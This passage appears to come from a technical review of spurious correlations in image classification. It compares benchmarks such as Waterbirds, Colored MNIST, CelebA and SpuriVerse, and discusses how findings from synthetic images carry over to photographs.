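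Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the test pictures and labels of the worst group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained in the usual way, and $M_{\text{reweighted}}$ is the same kind of network trained with more weight on pictures from small groups. A high $K$ means discouraging reliance on the correlation greatly helps the worst group. The size of the reported values suggests they are averages per picture. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the $K$ of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary one.

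Bell and colleagues tested $K$ by altering the pictures. $K$ rose when they strengthened the link between background and bird or covered the birds with noise, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise or painted them grey. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same number of pictures in each group. Its $K$ was also 1.32.

However, $K$ does not distinguish a sensible use of colour from a mistake. On Colored MNIST with its original probabilities, an ideal classifier for the ordinary training data and one for the reweighted data would together give a $K$ of about 0.96. The reported value for a trained network is 0.80, although that version of the dataset may use different probabilities. On CToy, both ideal classifiers would use shape and give a $K$ of zero, so any positive value would come from the way the networks learned.

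### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute $K$ for their dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that performs best on that benchmark. They tested this procedure by treating each of eight image datasets in turn as the new dataset. They compared it with using Group DRO, which has the best average over all benchmarks, and with using ReSample, which draws training images equally from every group and has the best average over the valid benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

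| New problem | $K$ | Group DRO | ReSample | Recipe | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Citybirds |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | Waterbirds |
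| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | MetaShift |
| Dollar Street (household objects by region) | low | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | NICO++ |
| Average | | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++, but its advantage was never much more than a point. On MetaShift it scored 7.7 points below ReSample, and because of this one result, always using ReSample did slightly better on average. MetaShift is also the only case in which the recipe applied a method chosen on digits to photographs. The closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, which was still not very close, with a difference of 0.62 in $K$.

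In the other direction, applying the recipe to results on Waterbirds identified the best method for Colored MNIST. Two cases are too few to show how well rankings carry over between digits and photographs, but they give no reason to trust a ranking from Colored MNIST alone.

The recipe needs a label for the confounded feature in every picture, and errors in these labels make $K$ less reliable. $K$ also depends on the network, so values for image and text networks cannot be compared. A low $K$ can mean that a network's errors have a cause other than spurious correlation. For example, networks recognise household objects less accurately in photographs from some parts of the world, but the low $K$ of the Dollar Street dataset suggests that spurious correlation is not the main reason.

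### Larger learning rates: a result that held but weakened

Comparing benchmarks does not show whether a particular finding on synthetic images also holds for photographs. Researchers have to test the same claim on both kinds of data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this for a claim about the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes a network's weights. They claim that larger steps make a network rely less on spurious features.

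Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the simple, spurious feature first. Large steps then make the network very confident, including on the exceptions it gets wrong, and the usual loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose colour matches the class in all but 2.5% of the pictures, and a two-class network follows colour in all of them. If its score for the chosen class exceeds its score for the other by 1, the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the gap grows to 5, they contribute about 95%. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, much as if they had been given more weight.

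The researchers tested this on bit strings, altered images and photographs. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the learning rates they tried. The tests broke the link between the spurious feature and the label, except on CelebA, where the table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit strings | Fully connected | 55.3 | 85.7 |
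| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs joined to digits | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with corruptions linked to the class | ResNet-18 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| CelebA | Pretrained Swin Transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

The direction of the effect held on every kind of data, including Waterbirds, but its size varied. The range was 30 points on bit strings, 23 on Colored MNIST with a ResNet-18 and 7 on CelebA. This decline cannot all be attributed to the use of photographs, because the CelebA network was a different type, started from pretrained weights and used another training algorithm. The network also affects the range, which was only 3 points on Colored MNIST with a fully connected network.

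Even the best of these CelebA results is far below the roughly 87% that Group DRO reached in the tests by Bell and colleagues. The two set-ups differ, but a larger learning rate alone did not solve the problem on portraits. The claim is also limited to the case Barsbey and colleagues studied, in which the core feature predicts the training label perfectly, as in CToy. Their Colored MNIST, unlike the original, has no label noise, so the results do not show that a larger learning rate helps when colour is the better predictor.

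Related patterns also appeared in ordinary CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, where nobody had planted a correlation. Networks trained with larger steps were more accurate and, according to attribution maps, relied less on backgrounds and textures. Such maps are weaker evidence than the tests with planted features.

### A synthetic square, portraits and tissue samples

Bender and colleagues used the same protocol on three datasets. In Square, a generated dataset, the classifier has to judge the brightness of a square, which is confounded with the brightness of the background. In CelebA, hair colour again correlates with gender, and in Camelyon17, tumours correlate with the hospital. In Square and CelebA, the confounded feature predicted the label in 98% of the training pictures. Each test set was balanced and contained 1,000 pictures.

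The protocol repairs a classifier by retraining it on altered pictures. A generator alters a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, here another classifier trained without the confounding, is used to check whether the causal feature changed. If only the confounded feature changed, the researchers add the altered picture to the training set with its original label. They report the Gain, roughly the percentage of the remaining errors that the repair removes. For example, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% would be a Gain of 50.

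| Method for altering pictures | Square | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE (their own) | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |

All four methods lost more than half of their Gain between Square and the real images, and the best two, SCE and DiDAE, changed places. SCE uses masks to limit its changes to part of the image, which suits Square because the causal and confounded features occupy separate regions. On faces, it often painted masks and textures that did not look like part of a face. The evidence for the change of order is weaker on Camelyon17, where DiDAE's result had a standard deviation of 10 points, than on CelebA. The researchers ran SCE only once on each real dataset.

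Other results from Square also held less well on photographs. Having the teacher make one decision about each kind of change, instead of judging every altered picture, takes less work. This did not lower the Gain on Square (80.1 compared with 79.2), but on CelebA it lowered the Gain from 32.7 to 20.9 because the kinds of change were harder to separate. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, two methods that suppress the confounded feature inside the network, tied at 56.2 on Square, but on a NICO++ task of telling crocodiles from lizards, one scored −5.0 and the other 10.7. The methods probably differed on NICO++ because the confounded feature there is an entire natural background, whereas in Square it is a single brightness value.

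One method did worse than another on both synthetic images and photographs. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of a fixed network and tried deleting the confounded feature from that output. This worked less well than retraining on altered pictures, scoring 53.4 against 84.7 on the synthetic Square dataset and 22.6 against 70.6 on the CelebA photographs. They suggest that the fixed network stores the same concept in several places, so deleting one copy leaves the others. The gap was larger on CelebA, where the fixed network was CLIP, a model pretrained on other data.

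These experiments differed in more than their images. DiDAE relies on a separate network to represent the images, and for Square the researchers trained this network on the true brightness values, which do not exist for faces or tissue. Part of DiDAE's decline may therefore come from a poorer representation, but anybody who works with photographs will face this difficulty too.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) similarly reports that, on medical data with added correlations, specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the added correlation. A method's large advantage on a strongly confounded dataset such as Colored MNIST may therefore shrink or disappear when the confounding is milder.

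### SpuriVerse: from real errors to generated images

In all these studies the researchers first chose a confounded feature and then looked for its effects. Yang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from the mistakes of models that answer questions about images and used generated pictures to confirm the cause. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing collections and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
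2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
4. Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the misleading feature.

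This left 124 correlations, each with its original question and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature, for 1,364 questions in all.

The last step is a useful check, but with only ten pictures per description, a case can pass it by chance. Suppose the feature has no effect and a model answers half of the questions correctly with or without it. The two scores will still differ by 30 points or more in the required direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. The human review makes such false cases less likely, but some of the 124 could still be due to chance.

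Of the fifteen models tested, the best scored 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best closed model scored 37.1%. On the generated pictures, the best score was 51.5%, while on other questions from the same collections the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores below chance are less surprising given that one strong model had already answered every question wrongly and each question has a tempting wrong answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not show how well current ones would do.

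The transfer result is the most relevant to generated images in general. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on original questions about unseen correlations rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original questions, and to 78.4% after training on generated pictures. Training on ordinary questions did not help, so more training alone does not explain the improvement. Llama-3.2-11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0% with the generated pictures.

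Training on generated images can therefore help a model on real ones, but it is less clear what the models learned. After the training, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama. The misleading feature in the training pictures always suggested a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding the most obvious answer, without looking more carefully at the scene. Adding pictures in which the obvious answer is correct, such as someone holding an umbrella in the rain, would help to show whether the models had learned to do this. When ordinary questions were mixed into the training, Qwen's accuracy on such questions fell less, to 74.5%, and it scored 64.8% on the unseen correlations.

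### Do natural benchmarks contain the shift?

A test on unaltered photographs can settle the question only if the confounded feature changes between training and test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in many popular benchmarks it does not change in a harmful way. Ordinary training often achieves the highest accuracy on the shifted test data, and networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. If networks gained accuracy from correlations that later failed, those with higher accuracy on familiar data should be less accurate on shifted data.

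Colored MNIST and CToy illustrate when this reasoning works. Suppose networks differ only in the share $t$ of conflicts in which they follow colour. On Colored MNIST, their accuracy is $0.75+0.1t$ on training-like pictures and $0.75-0.65t$ on reversed ones, so networks that do better on the first do worse on the second. On CToy with one block, the two accuracies are $1-0.2t$ and $1-t$, which rise and fall together even though a network that always follows colour gets every reversed picture wrong. A rising line is therefore good evidence against reliance on correlations that improve accuracy on training-like pictures, but it does not rule out shortcuts that are less accurate than the causal feature even on those pictures.

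FMoW, the set of satellite images with a known imbalance between African and other regions, is a plausible example of a missing shift. Lynch and colleagues point out that its test images come from later years and do not reverse the correlations in the training data. A method could therefore pass this test and still depend on those correlations.

An average can also hide a harmful shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets and found groups of related pictures, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Suppose that for each additional point of ordinary accuracy, networks lose 0.3 points on 55% of the shifted pictures and gain 1.2 points on the rest. The average still rises by almost 0.4 points. Because such a search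 can also find accidental patterns, a negative relationship found this way has to hold for networks that were not used to select the pictures.

These findings suggest one possible reason why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training matched specialised methods on seven datasets. Most of those datasets may have contained little for the specialised methods to correct.

### From toy to photograph in order

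A developer can move from synthetic images to photographs in steps, giving up one kind of control at each. The table lists the steps and what the result of each one supports.

| Step | What the experimenter controls | If the method fails | If the method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic images, such as CToy or Square | Every feature and its probability | It does not work under these known conditions, provided the network can read the shapes | It can work for this causal graph and these probabilities |
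| Altered photographs, such as Waterbirds | One added feature and its link to the label | Real detail, pretraining or traces of the editing may be the obstacle | It copes with one known feature among realistic ones |
| Resampled photographs, such as a selection from CelebA | How often recorded attributes occur together | The chosen attribute or an unrecorded one may be responsible | It works on unaltered pictures for the attribute in question |
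| Natural shifts, such as new places or years | Nothing except which data to collect | It does not help in this setting, for reasons that may have nothing to do with confounding | It is useful in this setting, but not necessarily because it removes confounding |

Resampled images look more natural than pasted ones, but resampling gives the experimenter less control. Including more blond men from CelebA also changes how often the attributes correlated with being a blond man, such as age, lighting or hairstyle, appear in the data. In Waterbirds, the experimenter can paste the same bird onto both types of background. If the prediction changes, the cause must be either the background or some trace of the pasting, and repeating the test with several backgrounds of each type helps to separate the two.

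A method that succeeds on synthetic images still needs to be tested on real ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that did very well on synthetic tasks lost a lot of accuracy under the natural shifts in WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue samples. Success on photographs also can't replace the synthetic test if the two tests measure different things. Tang and colleagues tested CiiV on photographs as well as on CToy, but the tests on photographs measured its resistance to attacks, not whether it ignored a known confounded feature.

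Steps from synthetic images to photographs are easiest to compare if the experimenter keeps the network, tuning, measure and strength of the correlation the same. For example, the experimenter could train a ResNet-18 on coloured shapes, on Waterbirds and on a selection of portraits, with the label matching the confounding feature in 95% of images each time, and report worst-group accuracy for each. If a method fails only on the portraits, the experimenter could next try an intermediate version, such as the same faces pasted onto two kinds of background. If it already fails on Waterbirds, replacing the backgrounds with two plain colours would show whether the complexity of the scenery causes the failure.
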